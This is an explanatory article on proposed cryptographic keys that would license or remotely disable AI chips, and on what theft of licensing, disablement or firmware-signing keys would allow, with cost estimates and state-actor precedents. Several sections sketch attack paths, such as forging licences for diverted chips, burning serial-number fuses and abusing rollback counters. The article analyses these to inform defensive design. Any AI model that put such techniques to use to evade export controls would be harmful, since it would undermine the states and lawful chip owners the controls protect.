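# Theft or compromise of the keys that license or disable AI chips

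## What are AI chip governance keys, and do any exist yet?

An AI chip is a processor designed for the huge amount of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. The United States has restricted exports of the most capable ones to China since October 2022. Smugglers have moved chips around such controls, as described in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A government has little control over a chip once it has crossed the border, so researchers and at least one member of Congress have proposed building the control into the chip itself. The chip would run only with a current, digitally signed permission, or it would stop when it received a signed order.

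A governance key is a secret signing key whose signatures determine whether, or how, an AI chip runs. The body that holds the key and issues the permissions or orders is called the authoriser, and might be a chipmaker, a regulator or a group of states. The idea is appealing because one short secret could govern millions of chips anywhere in the world. This is also its main weakness, since anyone who copies the secret gains the authoriser's power over those chips.

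Chipmakers already hold one kind of governance key, which they use to approve the low-level software a chip loads. As far as the public record shows, keys that license AI chips or switch them off exist only in proposals.

### How a signature can control a chip

Digital signatures depend on a pair of mathematically linked numbers. The owner keeps one, the private key, secret and shares the other, the public key. Applying the private key to a message produces a signature, a short string of digits. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature belongs to that message and came from the matching private key. If someone alters even one character of the message, the check fails.

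In the chip proposals, the chip contains the public key and a circuit or program that checks signatures, while the authoriser keeps the private key. Engineers say that a chip "trusts" a key when it accepts signatures that match it. The chip checks only the signature, so it cannot distinguish a regulator's official from a thief who has copied the private key. Either could issue commands that every chip that trusts the key would obey.

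*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes using the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA) for this purpose, which is already widely used elsewhere. Its private key is a large random whole number, *d*. Its public key is a point *Q* on an agreed curve, which the owner computes by adding together *d* copies of a fixed starting point *G*, so *Q* = *dG*. Computing *Q* from *d* is quick, but nobody has published a practical way to compute *d* from *Q* on today's computers.

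To sign, the holder condenses the message to a number *z*, picks a fresh random number *k*, and computes the signature (*r*, *s*), where *r* is the horizontal coordinate of the point *kG* and *s* = (*z* + *rd*)/*k*. (Division here is modular, meaning that numbers wrap round at a fixed prime.) The chip, which doesn't need *d*, computes the point (*z*/*s*)*G* + (*r*/*s*)*Q* and accepts the signature if that point's horizontal coordinate is *r*. Since *Q* = *dG*, the sum is ((*z* + *rd*)/*s*)*G*, which equals *kG* if the signer used *d*.

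Petrie's choice follows from that last property, because an attacker who dissects the chip finds only a public key, which was never secret. He also sketches back-up circuits that use symmetric cryptography, where the chip and the authoriser share the same secret, in case quantum computers can one day work out private keys from public ones. A thief could steal that shared secret from either the chip or the authoriser.

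### One licence, from request to halt

Petrie's 2025 design places thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, among the circuits that do a chip's computing. Each block controls a minor task that the chip cannot do without. In his simplest example, the block controls a switch that sends a packet of data left if its address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. If the switch stops, the whole computation goes wrong. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, nearly all for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would use roughly 0.5% of the transistors in an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip with 80 billion transistors.

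When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero and its task is switched off. Each block first generates a nonce, a single-use number, by drawing 128 random bits from a small oscillating circuit. The chip gathers the nonces from all its blocks, about 10 kilobytes of data, and exports them as a request, most likely to the chip's owner, who forwards it to the authoriser.

If the authoriser approves this owner to run this chip, it signs a licence for each nonce with its private key and sends the licences to the chip, which distributes them to the blocks. Each block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer hardwired into the circuit, and checks that the licence matches the block's own nonce. If both checks succeed, the block adds a set amount to its allowance and switches its task on. Every operation lowers the allowance by one. When the allowance reaches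 zero, the block halts the task, and the chip is useless until a new licence arrives. Turning the chip off and on also resets the allowance to zero.

The nonce is there to stop an owner from using one licence over and over. Petrie puts the chance that a fresh nonce matches any earlier licence at about 10⁻²⁵, on the assumption of 36 trillion earlier licences. (The factors he lists, a thousand blocks on each of a million chips with two licences a day for five years, multiply to 3.65 trillion, so the chance is ten times smaller than he calculates. Nothing in the design turns on the slip.)

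Petrie uses the term "deadman's switch" for this expiring-licence design, in which the chip stops unless it keeps receiving licences. A short licence lets the authoriser cut off a chip quickly, but it also means that a broken network connection soon stops lawful work. Petrie suggests making each licence valid for some days so that owners have time to find another channel for receiving the next one.

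### The firmware version and the stop command

Hardwired blocks require new chips, but a year earlier Petrie had designed a version for chips already on the market. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (2024) puts the licence check in firmware, the low-level software that a chip loads as it starts. He estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six, and that the firmware could be deployed within a year, compared with two to four years for a hardware version.

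In this scheme, a licence is a small file that contains one chip's identity number, a serial number for the licence and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. Petrie's sample licence grants 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under eight days at an illustrative speed of 1.5 billion cycles a second. When the chip starts, it searches its permanent memory for a licence that names the right chip, has a higher serial number than any it has used before, grants a sensible allowance and has a valid signature. It marks the serial number as used and runs. When the allowance runs out, the chip halts and looks for the next licence.

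The serial number replaces the nonce, so a regulator can sign firmware-style licences weeks ahead without any message from the chip. That suits data centres with no outside connection, but it also lets an owner stockpile licences to use after the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie proposes attestation, in which a chip signs a report of its own identity and the software it runs. A regulator could require attested proof that the old licences have been used up before it signs new ones. The 2025 design leaves much less room for hoarding, because each licence works only with a nonce that a particular block has generated.

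The firmware version is also easier to break because a single program does the checking. Petrie concedes that physical attacks on the hardware could defeat it, though he thinks they would be expensive and hard to repeat reliably across thousands of chips. The 2025 paper addresses this weakness with a design that would force an attacker to disable most of several thousand separate circuits without damaging the logic beside them.

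In a stop-command design, a chip runs without a licence until it receives a valid signed order to stop or slow down. The authoriser signs an order naming a chip or a batch of chips and sends it over a network. Each chip that receives the order checks the signature before halting or slowing down. Honest owners would hardly notice the system, since they need no regular contact with the authoriser and a network failure doesn't stop their chips. The design is weak against smugglers. Petrie rejected it in 2025 because there is no reliable way to get an "off" signal to chips in unknown places, behind shielding and away from the internet. A careful smuggler would keep a diverted chip, meaning one held by someone the rules bar from having it, in roughly these conditions.

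### Licensing, disablement and firmware-signing keys

The two designs need different keys. A licensing key signs licences, so a thief could use it mainly to run chips that should be idle. A disablement key signs orders to stop or degrade chips, so a thief could use it to shut down chips in legitimate use.

A firmware-signing key is the key a chipmaker uses to approve firmware. It predates any plan for AI governance. According to Nvidia's product brief for the H100, which Petrie quotes, a separate security component authenticates the chip's firmware before the chip can start. This check is an ordinary security measure, meant to stop intruders from loading doctored firmware. But it also gives the chipmaker final control over what the chip does at the lowest level, so the firmware-signing key counts as a governance key even though no regulator is involved.

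In the 2024 design, the licensing key depends on the firmware-signing key. The regulator's public key sits inside the firmware file, and only the chipmaker's signature protects that file from alteration. Anyone able to sign firmware could replace the regulator's key or remove the licence check, so Petrie warns that both private keys need guarding. In the 2025 design, the public key is part of the physical circuit, and the blocks treat everything outside themselves as untrusted, including the on-chip controller that carries licences. Bad firmware could still keep licences from reaching the blocks, but it could not forge one. The drawback is that nobody can change the public key or the rest of the circuit after the chip is made.

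Each kind of key can be divided further, as in web security, into a root key and an issuing key. Petrie's illustrative figures show why an authoriser would want both. If each of a million chips has a thousand blocks, and each block needs two licences a day, the authoriser must produce two billion signatures daily, or about 23,000 every second. A key with that workload has to be kept on machines that are always running and connected to other systems. The usual remedy is to use an issuing key for the daily work and keep the root key offline in a vault for rare occasions. The root key signs a certificate, a short statement that a given issuing key is genuine. The chip stores only the root's public key, which it uses to check the certificate. It then checks the licence against the issuing key named in the certificate. If a thief copies the issuing key, the authoriser can use the root key to certify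 a replacement, though chips also need some way to learn that the old certificate is no longer valid. Petrie's 2025 paper allows for more than one hardwired public key but does not set out this hierarchy, so whoever builds the system would have to decide whether to use it.

### Who would hold the keys

The proposals are vaguer about who would issue licences than about the circuitry. The CNAS report describes "operating licences" that a chip owner must renew periodically. A dedicated security module on the chip would block it from operating if its licence or firmware was out of date. Renewals would come from "the manufacturer (or a regulator)", but the report's summary does not specify which. According to the report, the scheme requires no secret monitoring or back door, and some commercial hardware already uses licences of this kind.

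RAND, a research organisation that works largely for the US government, published a similar idea, also in January 2024. Petrie treats the RAND and CNAS proposals as describing the same mechanism, offline licensing, in which chips work only for owners who have regulatory approval. The RAND report concerns chips that might earn an exemption from two categories of US export control, so the Commerce Department, which administers those controls, would probably grant the approval. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that RAND's researchers would adapt the performance counters already present on the H100 and add logic to cap them at the figure a licence sets. This is the cheapest of the approaches he compares, but he judges it the weakest against a determined adversary because the counters were designed for debugging and firmware can access them.

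Petrie's 2024 paper comes closest to dividing the work between regulator and chipmaker. He would keep licensing decisions away from chipmakers because refusing a customer a licence is bad publicity, which gives them a conflict of interest. The regulator would sign licences, and the chipmaker would distribute them from servers it already runs. The chipmaker would never handle the licensing key, so it could not approve a licence by accident. But it would keep the firmware-signing key, so the separation is incomplete. By 2025 Petrie had set aside the question of who should control licensing, mentioning domestic regulators and the members of an international agreement as candidates.

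CNAS suggests that governments might mandate the security features first and leave them unused until a need arises. The authoriser would still have to be chosen early if the public key is hardwired into the chip, because someone must generate the key pair before the first chip leaves the factory. They must then keep the private key safe for years in which it may go unused.

### What exists in December 2026

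A public licensing regime for AI chips is still only a proposal, and the engineering is immature. Licences of this type depend on on-chip metering, which counts operations. Ansari says metering still needs research and development, and he cites other researchers who say no functional prototypes exist. He also repeats a CNAS estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years of work, and that it would take four more years before enough of the world's chips carried the mechanism.

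Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, denies having any disablement key. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, written for the company by David Reber, states that its processors contain no kill switches and should not contain any, since they would be a gift to hackers. In December 2025 the trade site Fudzilla quoted Nvidia as saying that no feature of its chips allows the company "or a remote actor" to disable them. These are Nvidia's own assurances and cover only its own products. They also do not contradict anything in Petrie's 2024 paper. A firmware-signing key lets a chipmaker add restrictions later, but it is not a remote off-switch, because the owner ordinarily has to install the new firmware. Nvidia introduced limits on cryptocurrency mining in 2021, and Petrie thought licensing would probably be simpler to implement, since the chip would not have to distinguish between types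 of work.

Nvidia does offer a way to check on chips, through a service called Fleet Intelligence. Customers install a small program, or agent, on their machines. According to Nvidia, the agent collects measurements of a chip's firmware and configuration, the chip signs them with credentials that trace back to an Nvidia root, and an Nvidia server compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. This process, called attestation, runs daily or on demand. The agent reads data but changes nothing on the host machine. Attestation works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

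In this system the chip signs and Nvidia checks the signature, the reverse of a licensing scheme, so the keys prove what a chip is but do not control it. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to use the tool, so that Commerce Department auditors can verify which chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors.

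The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, also focuses on location. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Straits Times' *Tougher curbs on AI chip sales to China likely*. According to Infobae, which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, the mechanism could be site inspections or sworn company declarations instead of a chip that signals its position when it goes online. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster of Illinois, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, but not in writing, that they could comply. Nvidia has not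 confirmed his account. Even if the Act works as intended, it would only show where a chip is, and would not give anyone a way to switch off a chip found in the wrong place.

The Act is close to becoming law but has not yet been enacted. Its supporters have been trying to attach it to the defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include it, Maggie Eastland reported the next day. At that point negotiators had not released the defence bill's final text, and Congress had not passed it. Congress has passed a defence authorisation bill every year for half a century, so the Act has a good chance of becoming law.

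In 2025 Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill that would both track chips and prevent them from starting up without a proper licence under export controls. The Chip Security Act includes only the tracking. In November 2026 he said that he would introduce a stricter measure the following year, under which advanced processors would need operating licences and each chip would have to verify its own. Ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?*, an Israeli account of the same plan, also says that a chip would need a valid licence to run. Neither account identifies who would hold the licensing key or how often a chip would have to renew its licence. Foster's party will control both chambers from January 2027, which improves the bill's chances of a hearing, though not necessarily of passage.

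## What can a thief do with a licensing key, and what with a disablement key?

Foster's planned bill would make a licensing key part of export enforcement, and so worth stealing. Stealing it would differ from stealing a disablement key in almost every practical way.

| | Stolen licensing key | Stolen disablement key |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains | Holders of diverted chips | Anyone who profits from an outage, such as a rival or an extortionist |
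| Who bears the harm | The states whose controls fail, and the public if the chips train something dangerous | Lawful owners and their customers |
| Speed | Slow: the gain grows with each hour of computing | Fast: chips stop when the order arrives |
| Visibility | Low: the chips run out of sight | High: owners see their machines stop |
| Reversibility | Nobody can take back computing already done | Depends on whether the order pauses the chip or damages it |
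| Does the thief need chips in hand? | Yes, or a customer who has them | No, but the order needs a route to the chips |

### Running diverted chips with a stolen licensing key

Suppose a thief has copied the licensing key for Petrie's 2025 design and an accomplice has a warehouse full of diverted chips. The accomplice sends the chips' nonces to the thief instead of to the authoriser, the thief signs a licence for each nonce, and the chips' security blocks accept the licences. Petrie acknowledges that a thief could generate unlimited valid licences this way and bypass the off-switch completely. His physical defences would not help, because the thief leaves the circuits intact and uses them as designed.

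Signing licences takes little computing power. If each chip has a thousand blocks, Petrie's illustrative figure, and each block needs two licences a day, 20,000 chips would need 40 million signatures a day, or about 460 a second. One ordinary server can produce that many.

Rohlf (2024), in a critique of the RAND and CNAS proposals, argues that the cost of defeating such a system should rise at least in proportion to the number of chips an attacker wants to free. His example of a bad outcome is a software flaw common to every chip, which an attacker finds once and then exploits everywhere. A copied licensing key creates the same problem, because once a thief has paid for the theft and unlocked one chip, unlocking another 19,999 costs almost nothing. Petrie built his 2025 design mainly to withstand a secret project with about a billion dollars and more than 10,000 chips to unlock. Such a project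 could find paying someone with access to the key far cheaper than editing the chips' circuits.

A thief would need even less under Petrie's 2024 firmware design. Its licences need no nonce, so anyone who can use the key can sign them weeks ahead. His sample licence lasts nearly eight days at the illustrative clock speed used earlier, so 24 of them would run one chip for 180 days, and 480,000 would run 20,000 chips for the same period. Signing that many would take eight minutes at a thousand signatures a second. An employee with brief access to the signing machine could therefore leave with half a year's supply without copying the key. The employee would also need the chips' identity numbers and some spare licences, because a chip loses the unused part of a licence when it powers off. In the 2025 design, each licence is tied to a fresh nonce, so the thief needs the key, or continuing access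 to it, for as long as the chips are to run.

A thief who could forge licences would have many possible customers. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, cites a median estimate that smugglers took about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024. A stock of 20,000 chips would be one-seventh of that number. Those chips need no licence to run today. If future chips did, a smuggled chip would be nearly worthless without a forged licence, so a licensing scheme that made smuggling less attractive would also make its own key more valuable.

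In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose that a national regulator or treaty body could halt large AI training runs by refusing to renew licences, and they identify licence forgery as a key risk to enforcement. Forged licences would be most valuable during such a halt, because the thief's chips would keep running while law-abiding competitors' chips stood idle.

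The authoriser might not learn of the theft for months, because a licence forged with the stolen key carries a genuine signature, and a diverted chip in a building with no network connection sends no reports. By the time the theft is discovered, the thief's customers could already have copied a trained model to other machines. They would also have strong reason to refuse an update that made their chips reject the stolen key.

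A thief can also use a licensing key to harm lawful owners, at least in the 2024 design as published. Each new licence in that design must have a higher serial number than the last, and Petrie suggests recording the latest number in fuses, which the chip can burn but cannot restore. A thief could sign a licence with the highest possible serial number and a tiny allowance, then slip it among the files that an owner loads. The chip would run briefly, burn the number into its fuses and reject every genuine licence that followed. Petrie does not discuss this attack. Firmware could block it by refusing large jumps in serial number, but that check would have to be added before the chips shipped.

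### Stopping other people's chips with a stolen disablement key

A thief with a disablement key doesn't need to have any chips, but does need a way to send orders to the chips they want to disable. If a chip accepts a correctly signed order from any source, the thief only needs to reach the network that the data centre uses to manage its machines. If orders must come through the authoriser's servers, the thief has to break into those as well.

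A thief with a disablement key is least likely to stop smuggled chips, because the thief would have no better way than the authoriser to reach chips that are hidden and disconnected. The theft would instead harm owners who follow the rules and keep their chips connected.

If one disablement order can name a whole batch of chips, a thief with the disablement key could stop thousands with a single signature. The thief might not need to stop most of a cluster to halt a large training job, because such jobs divide their work among many chips that exchange results at every step. When a few chips halt, the others wait until the operator removes the failed ones and restarts the job from its last saved copy.

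If a thief used a stolen disablement key to shut down a data centre, the owner would notice within minutes but might not understand what had happened. The order would carry the authoriser's valid signature, so it would look official. The owner might spend the first hours trying to find out whether a regulator had intended the shutdown.

Whether chips recover from a thief's stop order depends on what the order does inside them. If it only sets a switch that another signed order can reset, the authoriser can restart the chips, but the thief can keep stopping them until they no longer accept the stolen key. Owners could meanwhile protect the chips by disconnecting them from the network, but then the authoriser's genuine stop orders wouldn't reach them either.

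A design that physically damages the chip would be much more dangerous. Ansari describes a proposal in which tamper detectors permanently disable a chip by blowing microscopic fuses if someone breaks into its casing. In that proposal, only physical intrusion triggers the fuses. If a designer let a remote command blow them too, a thief with the disablement key could destroy chips on the other side of the world.

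### Destroying the key or blocking the licences

In an expiring-licence design, an attacker can stop chips without a disablement key. Petrie warns that permanently destroying every copy of the licensing keys would permanently disable the chips. Each chip would halt once it used up its remaining allowance, because nobody could sign another licence. His 2025 design hardwires the public key, so the authoriser could not switch to a new key pair. The keys could be lost through sabotage or by accident, such as in a fire or a botched backup.

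Under the 2024 firmware design, the chipmaker could replace a stolen licensing key by signing new firmware that contains a new public key for the regulator. Lawful owners would be eager to install it, but they would have to do so before their licences ran out or face an outage until the new firmware arrived.

Destroying the key has the opposite effect in a stop-command design, because the chips keep running and the authoriser can no longer stop them. The people with a reason to destroy a disablement key are therefore those who expect a stop order.

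An attacker could also block the service that issues licences, without needing any keys, by overloading its servers or cutting its connections. Licences that last for days would allow time to restore the service, and Petrie also suggests emergency channels, such as satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices. But in his 2025 design, a power cut during an outage would reset a chip's allowance and leave the chip idle, no matter how much of its licence remained. The 2024 design would let an owner store spare licences for such an emergency.

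The same dependence has worried buyers of American weapons. Kellerman reports that the F-35 fighter, which several US allies fly, does not contain the secret kill switch it is rumoured to have. However, he quotes an account by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman in which a former US defence official says that such systems rely on maintenance, software updates and intelligence that flow through the United States, which could block them. A chip that needs regular licences would depend on its authoriser in much the same way, even without a built-in stop command.

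Nvidia already sells software that shows how a lapse might unfold. It lets virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on shared hardware, use Nvidia's processors, and each machine needs a paid licence. According to Nvidia's *Licensing*, a page of product documentation, a virtual machine that starts without a licence runs at full capability for 20 minutes before its computing performance drops to an idle level. One that already has a licence but loses contact with the licence server keeps full capability for seven days by default. Full capability returns as soon as the machine obtains a valid licence. This suggests that a week is a reasonable allowance for an ordinary network failure, but it is no precedent for resisting smugglers, because the purpose is commercial and the check is in software rather than built into the chip.

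### Failing open and failing closed

A control fails closed if it denies permission when it breaks down, like a bank vault that stays locked in a power cut. It fails open if it grants permission, like a fire exit that unlocks. An expiring-licence design fails closed, because a chip that receives no new licence eventually stops working. The security module that CNAS proposes would also fail closed. A stop-command design fails open, because a chip that receives no command keeps running, so a smuggler can defeat it by unplugging its network cable.

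The RAND scheme is a little less strict. When a licence expires, the chip falls back to 1% of its computing performance, according to Ansari. At that speed, 20,000 diverted chips would do the work of 200, so the control would be almost as effective as a complete stop. But the remaining 1% would not help lawful owners much during an outage. A million chips would have the computing power of 10,000, and most services running on them would fail. The remaining 1% would be useful afterwards, if the slowed chips could still run diagnostics, save data and load a new licence.

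Ansari notes that RAND compared its scheme to Intel On Demand, which let customers pay to unlock features already present in their processors. The comparison is now somewhat weaker because Intel is discontinuing the product and archived its public code in November 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial software defined silicon initiative*. The article suggests that Intel may no longer have considered the product a priority, which is not evidence that the technology failed.

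A longer grace period would protect lawful owners better than a 1% fallback, but it would give diverted chips the same extra time. If every chip can run for 30 days after its last licence, a smuggler also gets those 30 days when the regulator cuts off the licences.

Designers of nuclear weapons face a similar conflict, known as the always/never problem. A weapon must always work when the proper authority orders its use, and it must never work otherwise. Extra locks make unauthorised use less likely, but they also make a genuine order more likely to fail. For a licensed AI chip, "always" means that an approved owner can run it, which fails if the licensing key is destroyed, and "never" means that nobody else can run it, which fails if the key is stolen.

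The two requirements conflict when the keys are backed up. Petrie recommends keeping several encrypted copies in different places to guard against destruction, but each copy is another target for a thief. Encryption reduces that risk, but someone must then keep whatever unlocks the copies from being stolen or lost.

AI chips differ from nuclear weapons in two ways that favour more lenient rules. A data-centre chip works around the clock, so its owner starts losing money in the first hour of a false shutdown, whereas a warhead sits idle for nearly all of its life. One unlicensed chip is also almost harmless, unlike a single unauthorised nuclear explosion, and the danger grows with the number of chips and the time they run. An authoriser can therefore accept a few days of unauthorised use in exchange for fewer false shutdowns.

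### Why a stolen firmware-signing key may allow both harms

A thief with a firmware-signing key could do what both the licensing key and the disablement key allow. Firmware without the licence check would let a diverted chip run without another licence or any further contact with the thief. Firmware designed not to start would disable a lawful owner's chip. Doctored firmware might also corrupt the chip's calculations or leak its owner's data, which a thief could not do just by signing licences or stop orders.

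The holder of a diverted chip would install such firmware willingly, but to get it onto a lawful owner's chip, the thief would have to deceive the owner or break into the system that distributes updates. Some governance proposals would make this easier. Under the CNAS plan, the security module could force owners to install an update that fixes a known firmware flaw. That would close security holes quickly, but it could also spread a thief's firmware quickly if the thief passed it off as the required update.

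The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) proposes a certified firmware layer that checks whether a chip complies with a flexible set of rules, which might limit the type and size of computations or require a regulator's licence. Governments would agree on the rules multilaterally. But if chips accept any rules that arrive in correctly certified firmware, someone who stole the certifying key could replace the agreed rules with their own.

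Rollback protection, a standard security feature, could make the damage harder to repair. Chips with this feature keep a counter of the oldest firmware version they will accept, and the counter can only go up. Petrie relies on this to stop owners from reinstalling old firmware that has no licence check. A thief could sign malicious firmware with a very high version number and then advance the counter, so that the chip would reject the chipmaker's genuine firmware as out of date. The chipmaker could respond with an even higher number, unless the thief had already used the highest one the counter could hold.

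In Petrie's 2025 design, this thief could use malicious firmware to withhold a chip's licences but not to forge them.

Petrie points out that instead of stealing the key, an attacker could persuade a chipmaker's employee to insert a back door or create a modified firmware version. This is the only threat in this group that does not depend on a new law, because chipmakers already hold and use firmware-signing keys.

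### What the two thefts might cost

Suppose a stolen licensing key frees 20,000 diverted chips for 180 days, and a stolen disablement key stops one million chips for a week. One way to value this computing is by the rental price of H100 chips. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual transactions with specialist AI cloud companies stood at $2.74 per chip-hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53.

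| Illustrative case | Chip-hours | At $2.74 an hour | At $3.53 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 diverted chips run for 180 days | 86.4 million | $237 million | $305 million |
| One million lawful chips stop for a week | 168 million | $460 million | $593 million |

The outage costs about twice what the stolen licences are worth, but only because it affects 50 times as many chips. Per chip, at the transaction price, the stolen licences are worth about $11,800 and the outage costs $460. A licensing key is valuable because the thief can keep using it for months, and a disablement key because it can affect many chips at once.

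Rental prices inside China may be a better guide to what a smuggler's customer would save. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reports an October quote of about 14.58 yuan per chip-hour from a provider in east China, or $2.08 at an illustrative seven yuan to the dollar. At that rate, the freed chips' work would be worth $180 million. The quote was for a five-year lease that nobody had yet signed, and shorter leases cost more. Rent also covers electricity, buildings and staff, which the holder of diverted chips would still have to pay for, so the gain from forged licences would be smaller than any of these figures suggest.

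The outage figure is probably off in the other direction. Taking a million chips off the market would drive up the price of the rest, and rental prices were already rising. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, citing the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports increases since January of 35% for the H100, 120% for the newer B200 and 160% for the H200.

If the thief could disable the chips permanently, the owners would have to replace them. At an illustrative $25,000 each, a million chips would cost $25 billion, more than 50 times the cost of the one-week outage. Each month spent waiting for replacements would add about $2 billion in lost rent.

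These sums exclude the danger of what someone might train on the freed chips, since the thief's customers would pay the same rent whether their model designed pathogens or edited films. If each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, an illustrative figure for an H100 in training, 86.4 million chip-hours would amount to about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Ansari notes that the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The customers could use about twelve times that many in a single training run.

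The risk from a given number of chip-hours also grows over time. In a RAND study, *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) explains that once a leading AI system has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. More people then have a private reason to acquire the capability, and the gap between what they want and what a control regime will allow widens. The same 20,000 chips could therefore be used to do more harm in 2030 than in 2026, even if their rental value had fallen.

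The rent a company pays for chips also understates the harm from an outage, because it leaves out what the company's customers lose when the service fails. A hospital that uses an AI system to read scans may need only a few dollars' worth of computing an hour, but if the system goes down, the hospital has to find radiologists to do the work or make its patients wait.

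## Why would a state or a criminal group want the keys?

A government would value a stolen key for more than the money it saved on renting chips. Computing power that nobody is allowed to sell to a defence ministry may be worth far more to it than the market price, and stopping a rival's data centres for a day may matter enormously in a war but very little in peacetime. Which key a state would want depends on whether it is barred from buying chips, expects to fight a country that has them, or is home to the company that makes them.

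### States that cannot buy the chips

China would be the most likely customer for forged licences, because its companies are losing legal access to the best American chips. The defence bill that is expected to include the Chip Security Act would also include the AI Overwatch Act. Eastland reports that the Overwatch Act aims to block, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A Commerce Department rule of November 2026 was a first step towards stopping Chinese firms from using large clusters of chips remotely. Nvidia has also stopped selling China the H200, the most advanced chip that US rules allowed it to ship there. Each loss of legal access makes diverted chips more valuable, and would do the same for forged licences if future chips needed licences.

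A state could exploit forged licences better than a smuggling ring could, because it can hide a large site, supply the electricity and forbid the staff to talk. It would mainly want to keep the theft secret, as intelligence agencies have tried to do when stealing keys in bulk before.

In 2010 and 2011 the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, with support from its American counterpart, the NSA, tried to obtain the secret keys in mobile phones' SIM cards, according to documents that Edward Snowden gave to The Intercept (2015). One target was Gemalto, a Netherlands-based company that made about two billion SIM cards a year for some 450 phone networks. Each card holds a secret key, and the phone company keeps a copy. These keys are shared secrets rather than signing keys, but they are useful to a thief for similar reasons. An agency that has them can decrypt calls it picks up by radio, including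 calls it recorded earlier, without leaving a trace on the phone company's network.

The agencies got the keys without having to break the encryption. They searched the email of employees of card makers and phone companies for files of keys sent between them. In one two-week trial, they read the email of 130 people and collected nearly 8,000 keys. In another, they collected 85,000 from six email addresses. The documents give statistics for only three months of 2010, when the agencies took millions of keys, according to The Intercept.

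Gemalto disputes its part in this. Six days after the article appeared, Gemalto (2015) said that a British and American operation had "probably happened", but that the intruders had reached only its office networks, where it kept no SIM keys. It had never supplied the Somali phone company from which GCHQ recorded 300,000 keys, and card makers accounted for only 38 of the 1,719 key exchanges listed in one of the documents. This is good evidence that many of the keys came from elsewhere, but weaker evidence that Gemalto lost none, because the company spent less than a week investigating intrusions that were more than four years old and conceded that rare exceptions to its secure transfer system could have led to theft.

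According to both accounts, the agencies targeted keys in transit, and the method failed in Pakistan, where Gemalto says it used secure transfers. An authoriser that sent copies of an issuing key to several signing centres would create a similar opportunity for theft. Gemalto says that most SIM cards in the targeted countries were prepaid and used for only three to six months, whereas a stolen licensing key could stay useful for as long as the chips do if nobody replaces it.

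### States preparing for a war

A state at war would want the disablement key so that it could stop the data centres that its rival's armed forces and companies depend on. Russia used a cyberattack in this way on 24 February 2022, as its troops invaded Ukraine. The attack disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems on a European network owned by Viasat, an American company, and Western governments later attributed it to Russia. Viasat found that the attackers had got in through a badly configured remote-access system and sent the modems ordinary management commands, which overwrote data in their memory. The damage spread well beyond Ukraine, and thousands of wind turbines in Germany lost their remote monitoring.

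Viasat's modems ran the attackers' commands because the commands came from the network's own management system. Viasat's account does not mention a stolen signing key. Requiring signed commands would have stopped the attackers only if they could not also reach the signing machine. Similarly, an intruder who controls the authoriser's signing server can issue stop orders to AI chips without copying the key.

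China appears to have prepared for such an attack without carrying it out. In February 2024 American security agencies warned that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they link to the Chinese state, had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the United States. They said the group had kept access to some of them for at least five years and was preparing to disrupt them in a crisis. China denies involvement. The group relied mainly on stolen passwords and ordinary administrators' tools, so this too was not a theft of signing keys. But the case suggests that a state will keep a means of sabotage for years without using it, as the holder of a disablement key would have to do.

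One disablement key could work in every data centre whose chips accept it, whereas Volt Typhoon had to break into each organisation separately, and each could find and remove the intruders. That breadth would also be a problem for the attacker. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of its less advanced chips to China and the surrounding region in the three months to October 2026, according to Eastland. If the Chinese state sent a stop order to a whole batch of chips, it might shut down Chinese companies along with American ones, so it would want the chipmaker's sales records as well as the key, to find out which chips were where.

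### The state whose companies hold the keys

If an American company or regulator held a key, the US government could order or quietly ask the holder to use it, and would not have to steal it. The government might want to cut off an enemy, pressure an ally in a trade dispute or slow a competitor's research.

Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, shows how long intelligence agencies can secretly control a supplier. In 2020 The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970. It sold machines to more than 100 countries, and the two agencies had many of the machines weakened so that the agencies could read the messages. The German service left in the 1990s, and the CIA kept its stake until 2018. The agencies did not need to steal customers' keys because they controlled the design.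 If a government secretly weakened an AI chip's design in the same way, guarding the authoriser's key would not protect the chip's owner.

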